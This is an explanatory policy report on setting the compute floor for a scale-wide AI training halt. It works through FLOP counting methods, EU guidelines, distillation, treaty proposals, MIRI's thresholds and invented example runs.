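# Setting the compute band for a scale-wide AI training halt as algorithms become more efficient

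## Halting every training run of similar size

A scale-wide halt is a rule that takes effect when testers find that one AI model, the trigger model, has crossed a danger line that a regulator set in advance. The model might, for example, be able to break into well-defended computer networks, or copy itself onto new machines and keep running there. Its developer must then stop training, and so must every other developer whose training run is of comparable scale, even if no one has found fault with that run. The reasoning is that runs of similar size tend to produce models of similar ability, so if one model is dangerous, the others may soon be too.

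To apply the rule, a regulator has to decide what "comparable scale" means. The usual approach is to set a compute band, a range of training compute within which runs must stop. Runs below the band's lower edge, called the floor, may continue. The floor is harder to set because every year researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a run that looks too small to matter may produce a model as capable as the trigger model.

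### Compute and the stages of training

Developers measure the scale of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetic steps that the chips carry out during training. Heim and Koessler's 2024 study of how regulators use such totals, *Training Compute Thresholds*, gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 of these chips half a year. In practice it would take longer, because chips in real runs do not reach their rated speed.

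Training has two main stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict data, mostly text. Researchers track its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Post-training makes the model useful. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Inference is running a trained model. Models often give better answers when they use more compute during inference, for instance by reasoning at greater length, but a total of training compute does not include this.

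Scaling laws are patterns, found in past training runs, that relate the size of a run to its result. As training compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve, usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part of the loss by about the same proportion. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, though less smoothly. Scaling laws hold for a given set of methods. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute those methods need to reach a given level of performance. When someone finds a better architecture or training algorithm, the whole curve shifts, and the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model.

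### Why the band is drawn in compute

A regulator who wants to stop a dangerous run before it finishes needs a measure that is available before the model exists. Testers can measure capabilities only in a model that is at least partly trained, but Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate a run's total compute beforehand from the planned architecture and the amount of training data, and has good reason to do so carefully because large runs are expensive. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a company that rents out chips can see how much computing a customer used without looking at the customer's code or data. A developer also gains little by shrinking a run to stay under a limit, because with the same methods a smaller run produces a weaker model.

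Compute is only a weak indicator of danger. It correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but Heim and Koessler stress that each link is loose and call compute a very crude proxy. Newer evidence suggests that it has become cruder. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he argues that algorithmic progress has come to dominate the growth in capabilities, so total training compute now tracks a model's capabilities much less well than pretraining loss does.

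Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. They argue that the cruder the proxy, the less burdensome and less final the requirements attached to it should be. A scale-wide halt fits poorly with this view because it is about as burdensome a requirement as a regulator can impose. But they do accept precautionary measures based on compute, provided that developers can drop them once they prove unnecessary. A temporary halt could meet that condition if regulators examined the stopped runs and let the harmless ones resume.

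A regulator acting after a trigger also knows more than one who sets a threshold without that evidence. The regulator knows that a certain amount of compute, used with a certain set of methods, was enough to produce the dangerous capability, but not how much less would have been enough, and the floor depends on that amount.

Capability tests also have problems, which matter here because a test sets off the halt. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, note that changing the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score significantly, and that testers cannot foresee every dangerous capability. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot do a dangerous task in testing is probably safe in that respect, but one that succeeds at the task is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions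 about biology is very different from helping an amateur build a weapon. Righetti would prefer more conclusive tests, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could do the dangerous task with the model's help. A false alarm under an ordinary pause stops one developer's run, but under a scale-wide halt it stops every run in the band, which strengthens the case for requiring strong evidence before a halt is triggered.

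### Proposals for a halt

The closest thing to a legal text for a scale-wide halt is *Article IV* of a draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The article bans the largest training runs, does not restrict the smallest, and requires states to report all runs in between to a new international body, the ISIA, before training starts. The ISIA may monitor the reported runs and ask for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. If it sees worrisome capabilities or behaviour, it can pause "a training run or class of training runs" until it judges that they can safely continue.

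The word "class" extends the order from one developer to many, but the article does not define it. Runs might form a class because they are of similar size, or equally because they share a training method or a type of data. The draft bans runs outright from 10^24 FLOP, hundreds of times below the largest runs developers have already carried out, so a pause on a class would only affect runs much smaller than those. Without such a ban, the band would have to cover the largest runs too.

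Scholefield and her co-authors propose something milder, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. States would agree on a compute threshold, and national AI safety institutes would audit every model above it during development, using capability evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states would have to ensure that its development paused. The institutes would set the threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Unlike some other proposals, the treaty makes no exception for an international research laboratory. Scholefield and her colleagues think it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

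This pause applies only to the model that failed its audit. A rival with an almost identical run could keep training until it failed an audit of its own. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty therefore provides most of what a scale-wide halt would need, including the auditors and the power to stop a run, but it has no rule for deciding who else must stop. *Article IV* outlines such a rule and leaves its content to the ISIA.

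The public debate of late 2026 is mostly about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei (2026), called for developers to pace their progress so that safety work could keep up, and said explicitly that this does not mean halting model training. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but argued that with current models an extra year or two would be well worth having. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The idea from the companies that is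 closest to a compute band comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who has suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and hold at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough to go further.

Politicians have been less receptive. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk echoed Amodei's September call, but Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, answered that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. The Chinese experts Qi quotes saw little difference between the American camps because they think both want to contain China. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, found experts doubtful that Trump and Xi would agree even to a slowdown, and a halt that binds developers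 in both countries is further off.

### Four invented runs

To compare ways of drawing the band, suppose that a developer has trained a model, T, with 5×10^26 FLOP, and that T crosses the danger trigger. Three rivals are about to start smaller runs, B, C and D. The regulator knows the planned size of each run but cannot know what the finished models will be able to do.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of T's compute | Efficiency gain needed to match T | Rough cost of the compute |
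|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5×10^26 | 100% | none | $350 million |
| B | 2×10^26 | 40% | 2.5 times | $140 million |
| C | 4×10^25 | 8% | 12.5 times | $28 million |
| D | 5×10^24 | 1% | 100 times | $3.5 million |

The fourth column shows how much less compute than T's methods a rival's methods would have to use for the rival's run to reach T's performance. The costs are scaled from Heim and Koessler's estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024. That estimate covers only chip rental for the final run, and computing has been getting cheaper, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the amounts.

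T is a realistic size. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Musk's company xAI, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers often keep such figures private, so larger runs may exist. But a leading model can be much smaller. 机器之心 reported that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them far less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. They would fall below B in the table. In a forum thread about the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov observed that "most" leaves open the possibility that the largest Claude models used more.

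The band may as well have no upper limit, because if T is dangerous, a larger run with methods at least as good is at least as worrying. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but people disagree about how far down the band should reach. B needs only a modest advantage in method to equal T, so a regulator would have trouble justifying a decision to let it continue. D needs a hundredfold advantage, but a small company or a well-funded university group could pay for a run like D, and there are many more of these than there are developers able to afford T. Each step down the table brings in more developers whose runs are probably harmless and gives inspectors more sites to watch.

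Suppose the regulator sets the floor at a tenth of T's compute, or 5×10^25 FLOP. This stops B but lets C and D continue. If C's developer has found methods that need 12.5 times less compute than T's, C will be as capable as T, and the halt will have missed a dangerous run. Heim and Koessler would call this floor underinclusive. The regulator could instead lower the floor to 10^24 FLOP, which stops all three. But if D's developer is using the same methods as T's, D will be far weaker than T, and quite possibly weaker than models already in public use. The lower floor would then be overinclusive, because it stopped a harmless run. Moving a floor measured in raw FLOP reduces the risk of one error only by increasing the risk of the other, because raw FLOP doesn't measure how efficient a developer's methods are.

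## What counts toward a run's compute total

A floor in raw FLOP also depends on what regulators count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. A broader definition can make the same model's total several times larger, which may be enough to put it above the floor.

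### Counting from the design or from the chips

Developers can estimate the total in two ways, which Epoch AI set out in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The architecture method starts from the model's design. It multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from), and then by six:

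C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, its developer enters 40 billion, and the total is one-fifteenth of what it would be if all of them were active.

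The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large runs. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one of the few large models with enough published figures to try both methods. It has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the architecture method gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP. For the hardware method, Meta reported 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and utilisation of roughly 40%. Multiplying chip time, peak speed and utilisation gives 4.4×10^25 FLOP, about 16% more than the architecture method.

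Part of the gap arises because the short formula leaves out some of the work a model does to relate the words in a long text to one another. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote, gives 4.06×10^25 FLOP with this work included. The rest of the gap is within the uncertainty about utilisation. At 38%, the low end of what Meta reported, the hardware method gives 4.2×10^25 FLOP.

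The two methods do not always agree this well. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The hardware method is especially prone to error when someone has to guess the utilisation. In the annex to its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) assumes 50% utilisation for an unnamed model with one billion parameters and arrives at 6.5×10^23 FLOP. The model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total under the architecture method, three times the largest dataset in the annex. Either the chips ran well below 50% utilisation, or they did a lot of work that the architecture method leaves out.

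A 1.4-fold difference between the two methods can decide whether a run near the floor has to stop. Run C has a planned total of 4×10^25 FLOP, under the example floor of 5×10^25. If that figure came from the architecture method, the hardware method might give 5.6×10^25, and C would have to stop. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean, which would put C at 4.7×10^25, just below the floor. They also think regulators should rely mainly on the hardware method, because outsiders can check it without learning a model's design. A regulator has to use the same approach for every run, including T, or comparing their totals means little.

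### The European definition

The most detailed official definition comes from the EU, whose AI Act places extra duties on developers of models above a certain compute total. The act counts compute from all activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before release. The European Commission published guidelines on how to apply this on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the same approach based on training compute, but gives later and conflicting dates. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

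The European Commission tells developers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This covers pretraining, post-training (including fine-tuning), and some of the compute used to prepare training data. Developers may use either counting method if they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%. That tolerance is reasonable for a rule that mostly triggers paperwork and safety testing, but it is large for a halt. A developer could honestly declare 4×10^25 FLOP for run C when the true total was 5.2×10^25, which is above the example floor.

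Halving the precision of a chip's arithmetic, meaning the number of bits used to store each number, roughly doubles its speed. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision. This seems right for a halt too, because Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 16 bits and at 32. An inspector using the hardware method still needs to know the number format, since a wrong guess can double or halve the result. The legal text should also cover integer operations. Otherwise a developer who managed to train in integer arithmetic could report close to zero "floating-point" operations.

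Erben and colleagues suggest that the six in the formula could fall to about 0.16 for BitNet, an experimental type of model whose parameters take very few possible values. Simple additions replace most of the multiplications in BitNet. But they derive the 0.16 from energy use, not a count of operations. A regulator who adopted it would let a developer divide its total by nearly 40 without showing that the model was any weaker.

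Like the Commission, Erben and colleagues leave out failed experiments and discarded runs. These help the final model only through what the staff learned from them, and counting them would penalise developers for doing research. The same reasoning applies to restarts. If a run crashes and resumes from a checkpoint, the training up to the checkpoint counts because its results survive in the weights (the trained values of the parameters), but the training lost in the crash does not. If the developer starts again from random weights, the count goes back to zero.

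When a developer builds on existing weights, the Commission includes the compute that went into them. Otherwise, a developer could split one large run into several small ones, each continuing from the last. A separate EU rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. Erben and colleagues mostly agree with including earlier compute, and where merged models share a base, they would count the base once. But for a mixture-of-experts model assembled from finished models, they would count only the largest component, because combining models mostly pools abilities they already have. If a developer trained ten models the size of run C and assembled them this way, the total would be 4×10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule, close to T's, but 4×10^25 under the exception, which is below the floor. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could hide compute like this, but see no evidence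 that they do. Developers would have much more reason to try under a halt, so the full sum is the safer rule.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training data that an AI model has generated. Generating it takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of the compute needed to train a model of the same size on that token. The total can still be large, because developers often generate far more data than they keep. If the data is not publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all of it, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100.

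For run C, counting the compute used to generate synthetic data could matter more than the choice of counting method. Suppose C's developer uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to generate 100 trillion tokens and keeps the best 10 trillion. Generating them takes 8×10^25 FLOP, twice as much as the training, and brings C's total to 1.2×10^26, well above the example floor. But the Commission leaves out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public data. If C's developer published the 100 trillion tokens before training, C's total would fall back to 4×10^25, although the finished model would be the same. A halt should at least count the compute a developer uses to generate its own data, whether or not it publishes that data.

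Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate most synthetic data. They argue that such data is reusable, like a dataset written by people, and that inspectors would struggle to tell which model produced it. They make an exception for data that depends on the current state of the model in training. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, because the program searched through many possible continuations, while learning from the move took about 10^11. Leaving out the search would have reduced the total by a factor of more than 500.

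Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, is harder to account for. The student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, but that compute usually isn't counted in the student's total. FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute, raised this objection when the Commission consulted on its guidelines.

A well-known early case is DistilBERT, which Hugging Face released in 2019. It has 66 million parameters, compared with 110 million for its teacher, Google's BERT, but it kept about 97% of BERT's score on a standard set of language tests. By the architecture method, training it took about 396 million operations per token, 40% fewer than training BERT. The teacher also had to process each token so that the student could imitate it, which took another 220 million operations per token. Including that work raises the total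 to 616 million and removes most of the saving.

Later work weakened the link between compute and capability much further, at least on narrow tasks. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liu and others, who fine-tuned small models on synthetic maths problems. A model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics, using about 2% as much compute as its original training, and one with only 125 million parameters reached 63%. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Small models trained this way seem to lack the broader reasoning ability of their larger teacher models. But a danger trigger may concern one narrow skill, such as breaking into networks, which a small model might acquire while remaining mediocre at everything else.

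Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's would give every student of T a higher total than T itself. If run D, with 5×10^24 FLOP, used T as its teacher, its total would become 5.05×10^26. Even a tiny model that runs on a phone and only summarises emails would exceed T's total. A developer who paid for access to another company's model would also often not know the teacher's total. Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to assign a student just the share of the teacher's compute that it benefited from.

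They would therefore count the compute for running the teacher during distillation, but not for training it. The Commission also excludes the teacher's training. Suppose T has a trillion active parameters and processes each of the 10 trillion tokens D trains on. Running T adds 2×10^25 FLOP, which makes D's total five times larger but still only half the example floor.

The Commission's rules can also conflict on whether a teacher model's training compute counts. Hugging Face initialized DistilBERT by copying every second layer of its teacher, BERT. BERT's training compute would count under the rule on existing weights but be exempt under the rule on distillation. A developer could avoid the conflict, and keep the teacher's compute out of the total, by starting the student from random weights.

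No way of counting the teacher's compute separates dangerous student models from harmless ones. A halt would do better to address distillation directly by banning training on the outputs of T or the other stopped models, whatever the size of the student. Much of the enforcement would fall to the developers of those models, who control access to them. The ban would do little about outputs that rivals had already collected.

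### Runs that are under way

When the halt begins, some runs will be partly complete. A regulator could judge them by the compute they have used so far or by the total their developers have declared. Run B has a declared total of 2×10^26 FLOP, so at 40% completion it has used 8×10^25. With the example floor of 5×10^25, B has to stop under either rule. If the floor were 10^26, B would have to stop at once if judged by its declared total, but could continue until it was half complete if judged by compute so far.

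Existing practice favours the declared total. The European Commission can require a developer to notify it before training ends, once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers of large models have a reliable estimate of the total by the time they commit the chips to pretraining, a few days to two weeks before it starts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that authorities approve medium-sized runs in advance, which they could hardly do without a planned total.

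A rule based only on the compute used so far would let every new run start and continue up to the floor, however large its developer planned to make it. Inspectors would have to watch each run closely enough to stop it there. But a rule based only on declared totals would give developers a reason to declare too little. B's developer could declare 4×10^25 FLOP, finish that run and then declare a second run that continues from the same weights.

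The halt should therefore stop a run if either figure is above the floor, and count compute from earlier runs whose weights the developer reuses. Developers could still revise their plans to stay under the floor. If the floor were 10^26 FLOP, B's developer could cut the declared total from 2×10^26 to just under 10^26 and finish a smaller model, since a new run of that size would be allowed. This would not work with a floor of 5×10^25, because B has already used more than that.

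Some developers may have no total to declare because they keep updating the same model indefinitely. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer notify regulators when it commits to a training plan that it expects will cross the threshold within a set period. A halt could similarly count the compute already used to train the model plus the compute the developer plans to use over, for instance, the next six months.

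## A fixed band in raw training compute

Once a regulator has a compute total for every run, the simplest rule is to compare each total with a single number, called the floor. The floor can be an absolute figure, such as 10^25 FLOP, which lawmakers set before anyone has trained a dangerous model. It can also be a share of the trigger model's compute, such as one tenth, which the regulator can calculate only when a model crosses the danger line.

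### Two ways to fix the floor

The table below applies three floors of each kind to runs B, C and D. The last column is T's compute divided by the floor, which is how many times as efficient as T's developer a rival would have to be to match T with a run just under the floor.

| Floor | In FLOP | B | C | D | Efficiency advantage needed to match T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of T's compute | 2.5×10^26 | continues | continues | continues | 2 times |
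| One tenth | 5×10^25 | stops | continues | continues | 10 times |
| One hundredth | 5×10^24 | stops | stops | stops | 100 times |
| Absolute | 10^26 | stops | continues | continues | 5 times |
| Absolute | 10^25 | stops | stops | continues | 50 times |
| Absolute | 10^24 | stops | stops | stops | 500 times |

A floor at half of T's compute would stop only runs close to T in size. It would allow even B, which needs just a 2.5-fold advantage to equal T. A floor at one hundredth of T's compute would stop D, but only because D's planned total is exactly at that floor, 5×10^24 FLOP. D's developer could cut the run by 1% and still train practically the same model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes this as a general defect of thresholds, which draw a sharp line even though most risks vary continuously.

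With an absolute floor, developers know in advance which training runs a halt would cover, and inspectors can act without first establishing T's total. But the floor may be higher than the compute used to train the model that set off the halt. If one of the 2026 Claude models that used less than 10^26 FLOP had set off the halt, a floor of 10^26 would have let every rival go on training models with the same amount of compute.

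A floor set as a share of T's compute avoids this problem because it scales with the trigger model. However, any error in T's total carries over to the floor. If T's developer reported 3.5×10^26 FLOP instead of 5×10^26, an error the European Commission would tolerate, the one-tenth floor would drop to 3.5×10^25, and C would have to stop. T's developer would have a motive to underreport, since its own run has already stopped and a lower floor would hold back more of its competitors.

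### Numbers in laws and treaty proposals

The best-known compute thresholds in law impose duties on developers but do not prohibit anything. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies from 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning, and mainly requires developers to be open about their safety practices. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, also used 10^26 FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler, it required developers to notify the government, conduct red-teaming and secure the model's weights.

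SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. At the rough prices given earlier for the four runs, that threshold would have covered run B ($140 million) but not run C ($28 million). A dollar limit would work poorly for a halt because the same sum pays for a larger run every year as computing gets cheaper.

A regulator who used one of these numbers for a halt would also inherit governments' current methods of checking them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that all three jurisdictions it examined rely on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of verifying them. A false report under the EU's rules lets a developer avoid some safety obligations, but under a halt it could let a dangerous run continue.

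In Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre separates AI development that governments should prohibit from development they should manage. He argues that a prohibition needs a definition that is as crisp as possible, along with practical verification and enforcement. He expects managed development to have many grey areas, which he would leave to strong institutions. Much of the appeal of a FLOP floor for a halt is that it is crisp.

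Aguirre includes a limit of each kind. As an example, he suggests prohibiting runs above 10^27 FLOP and requiring registration for those above 10^25. The US government would begin by asking companies to stop any new run that might exceed the higher limit. The request would cover companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips manufactured there.

Proposed thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce such agreements, compares those in four proposals. One is *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others, which has the same two limits as Aguirre's but requires a licence above the lower one. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil had recommended a much stricter rule, with a moratorium on runs above 10^24 FLOP and regulation above a lower "danger threshold".

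Koopmanschap and Barten also list a prohibition at 10^25 FLOP, which they attribute to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). That paper proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training beyond a critical threshold, but mentions 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling above which a run would face "higher scrutiny". Since Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, the group probably had a prohibition in mind.

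Some proposals exempt an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Bilge, in which only a joint laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, with a further limit at 2.5×10^25. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22, the lowest monitoring limit among the proposals.

| Law or proposal | Reporting, licensing or monitoring above | Prohibition above | Example runs prohibited |
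|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | none |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | none | none |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 | 10^27 | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | not specified | 10^25, on the stricter reading | T, B and C |
| *Taking control* | a lower "danger threshold" | 10^24 | T, B, C and D |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | T, B, C and D |

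The prohibitions differ by a factor of 1,000, largely because they have different purposes. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is about twice the size of the largest known run, so it would let developers scale up a little further before stopping them. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would force them to use less compute than they already do. Of Miotti's two proposals, *Taking control* set a limit that was a fiftieth of the largest run of its time, that of Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, which used about 5×10^25 FLOP according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The limit in *A Narrow Path* was above every known run.

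A scale-wide halt has to limit training runs to less compute than T used. T crossed the danger trigger with 5×10^26 FLOP, so a limit of 10^27 would allow another model like it.

### MIRI's case for 10^24 and 10^22

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains their two numbers. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it.

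MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially add to the risk of catastrophe. A compute limit that is too low wastes a great deal of value, and one that is too high could be disastrous. The limit is hard to set because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or even a model that can do AI research by itself. This can't be worked out from scaling laws, because they predict loss rather than real abilities, and because algorithms and data are improving quickly.

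MIRI also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous capabilities. It points out that AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and that there are anecdotal reports of AI speeding up research inside these companies. Tests offer limited reassurance because they often fail to bring out everything a model can do.

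MIRI concludes from this uncertainty that the limit should be conservative. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, and it accepts that models somewhat better than today's might be safe. But because it does not know how much better models can get before they become unsafe, it would keep new ones below the current frontier.

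The delay before an agreement takes effect is another reason for a low limit. MIRI expects a delay of one or two years, during which the compute needed for a given capability would keep falling, about threefold a year on the estimate it cites and probably faster. It chose 10^24 FLOP partly because this was a little below the training compute of two models it considered near the frontier, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5×10^24). At a threefold fall each year, 10^24 FLOP would be enough to match these models after only 15 to 18 months. If the agreement took two years, a developer could train a better model than either without exceeding the limit. MIRI would also restrict research to keep methods from improving further once the agreement was in force.

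Higher limits, by contrast, are easier to monitor. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10^24 on 1,000. MIRI acknowledges this but gives it little weight, though it does set the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident. Scher and colleagues add that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, and that watching runs between the two limits would help inspectors notice if methods were improving despite the agreement. Existing models could stay in use, with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on training them further.

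MIRI admits it is betting that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement begins, and that 10^22 FLOP is not enough even with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards.

Much of this reasoning also applies to a scale-wide halt, except that MIRI has no trigger model to measure from. A floor of 10^24 would guard against rivals up to 500 times more efficient than T. If efficiency improved threefold a year, starting from T's methods, that margin would last more than five years. A halt of a few months needs far less, but MIRI is planning for one that could last decades.

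### Whether 16 chips would take 730 days

Under MIRI's agreement, anyone could keep a cluster of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips without monitoring. MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which would be longer than any previous training run and might attract attention.

MIRI's figure is correct under Scher and colleagues' assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. Using 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 chips at 50% utilisation perform 1.58×10^16 operations a second. At that rate, 10^24 operations take 6.3×10^7 seconds, or 731 days. The same run would take four years with 16-bit numbers. If utilisation were 40%, roughly what Meta achieved for Llama 3.1, the 8-bit run would take two and a half years. MIRI's figure is therefore close to the shortest realistic time.

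But a developer willing to break the rules could connect more chips. At the same speed per chip, 100 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months, 1,000 would reach 10^25, and 10,000 would reach 10^26. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a hidden data centre with about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

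By this estimate, 10^26 FLOP is roughly the lowest floor that satellites could help to enforce against a secret four-month run. The estimate rests on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a developer who concealed a site would be harder to catch. To enforce a lower floor, inspectors would have to know where the chips are, so MIRI's agreement requires states to locate their chips, move them into declared facilities and track new ones from the factory. A regulator that had to order a halt at short notice would probably have no such system. It could still enforce a low floor against well-known developers, whose data centres are hard to hide, but not against a small group working in secret.

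### The objection that 10^24 is far too low

Some readers of MIRI's proposal objected that it is much too strict. One calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to reach 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest known run. This critic argued that the agreement should permit smaller runs, since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe. Even with 64 chips and methods ten times more efficient than today's, an unmonitored cluster would still need about 50 years to match frontier models. Another reader replied that algorithms had improved more than tenfold over the past 50 years.

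MIRI answered that the disagreement comes mostly from starting with different compute thresholds. The critic wanted to keep small clusters from reaching 5×10^26 FLOP, while MIRI wants to keep them from reaching 10^24 FLOP. MIRI added that 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the speed of the chips in the critic's calculation.

After a trigger, the critic's main premise no longer holds, because a run of 5×10^26 FLOP has produced a dangerous model. The argument still partly applies to smaller runs such as D, which may well be harmless, but the regulator does not know which methods their developers have.

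A second objection is that policymakers may dismiss MIRI's limit as a ban on models that current law does not classify as advanced, since it is ten times lower than the EU's threshold and a hundred times lower than California's. The reader who raised this suspected that lawmakers had chosen the legal thresholds for political feasibility, not from an analysis of safety. MIRI agreed and said it had concentrated on safety.

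That reply is fair about the danger, but the burden on developers also matters. Tiered rules usually reserve the heaviest obligations for the largest runs. A floor of 10^24 would prohibit runs that are too small for the EU to require even a risk assessment, and many of the affected developers would never have dealt with an AI regulator.

### How many runs a floor would stop

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed various training compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 40% of it to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided this among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they applied a similar method to the years 2020 to 2023, the actual numbers of models all fell within the method's 90% ranges.

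Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the range is 45 to 148. At the end of 2024, they counted about 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26.

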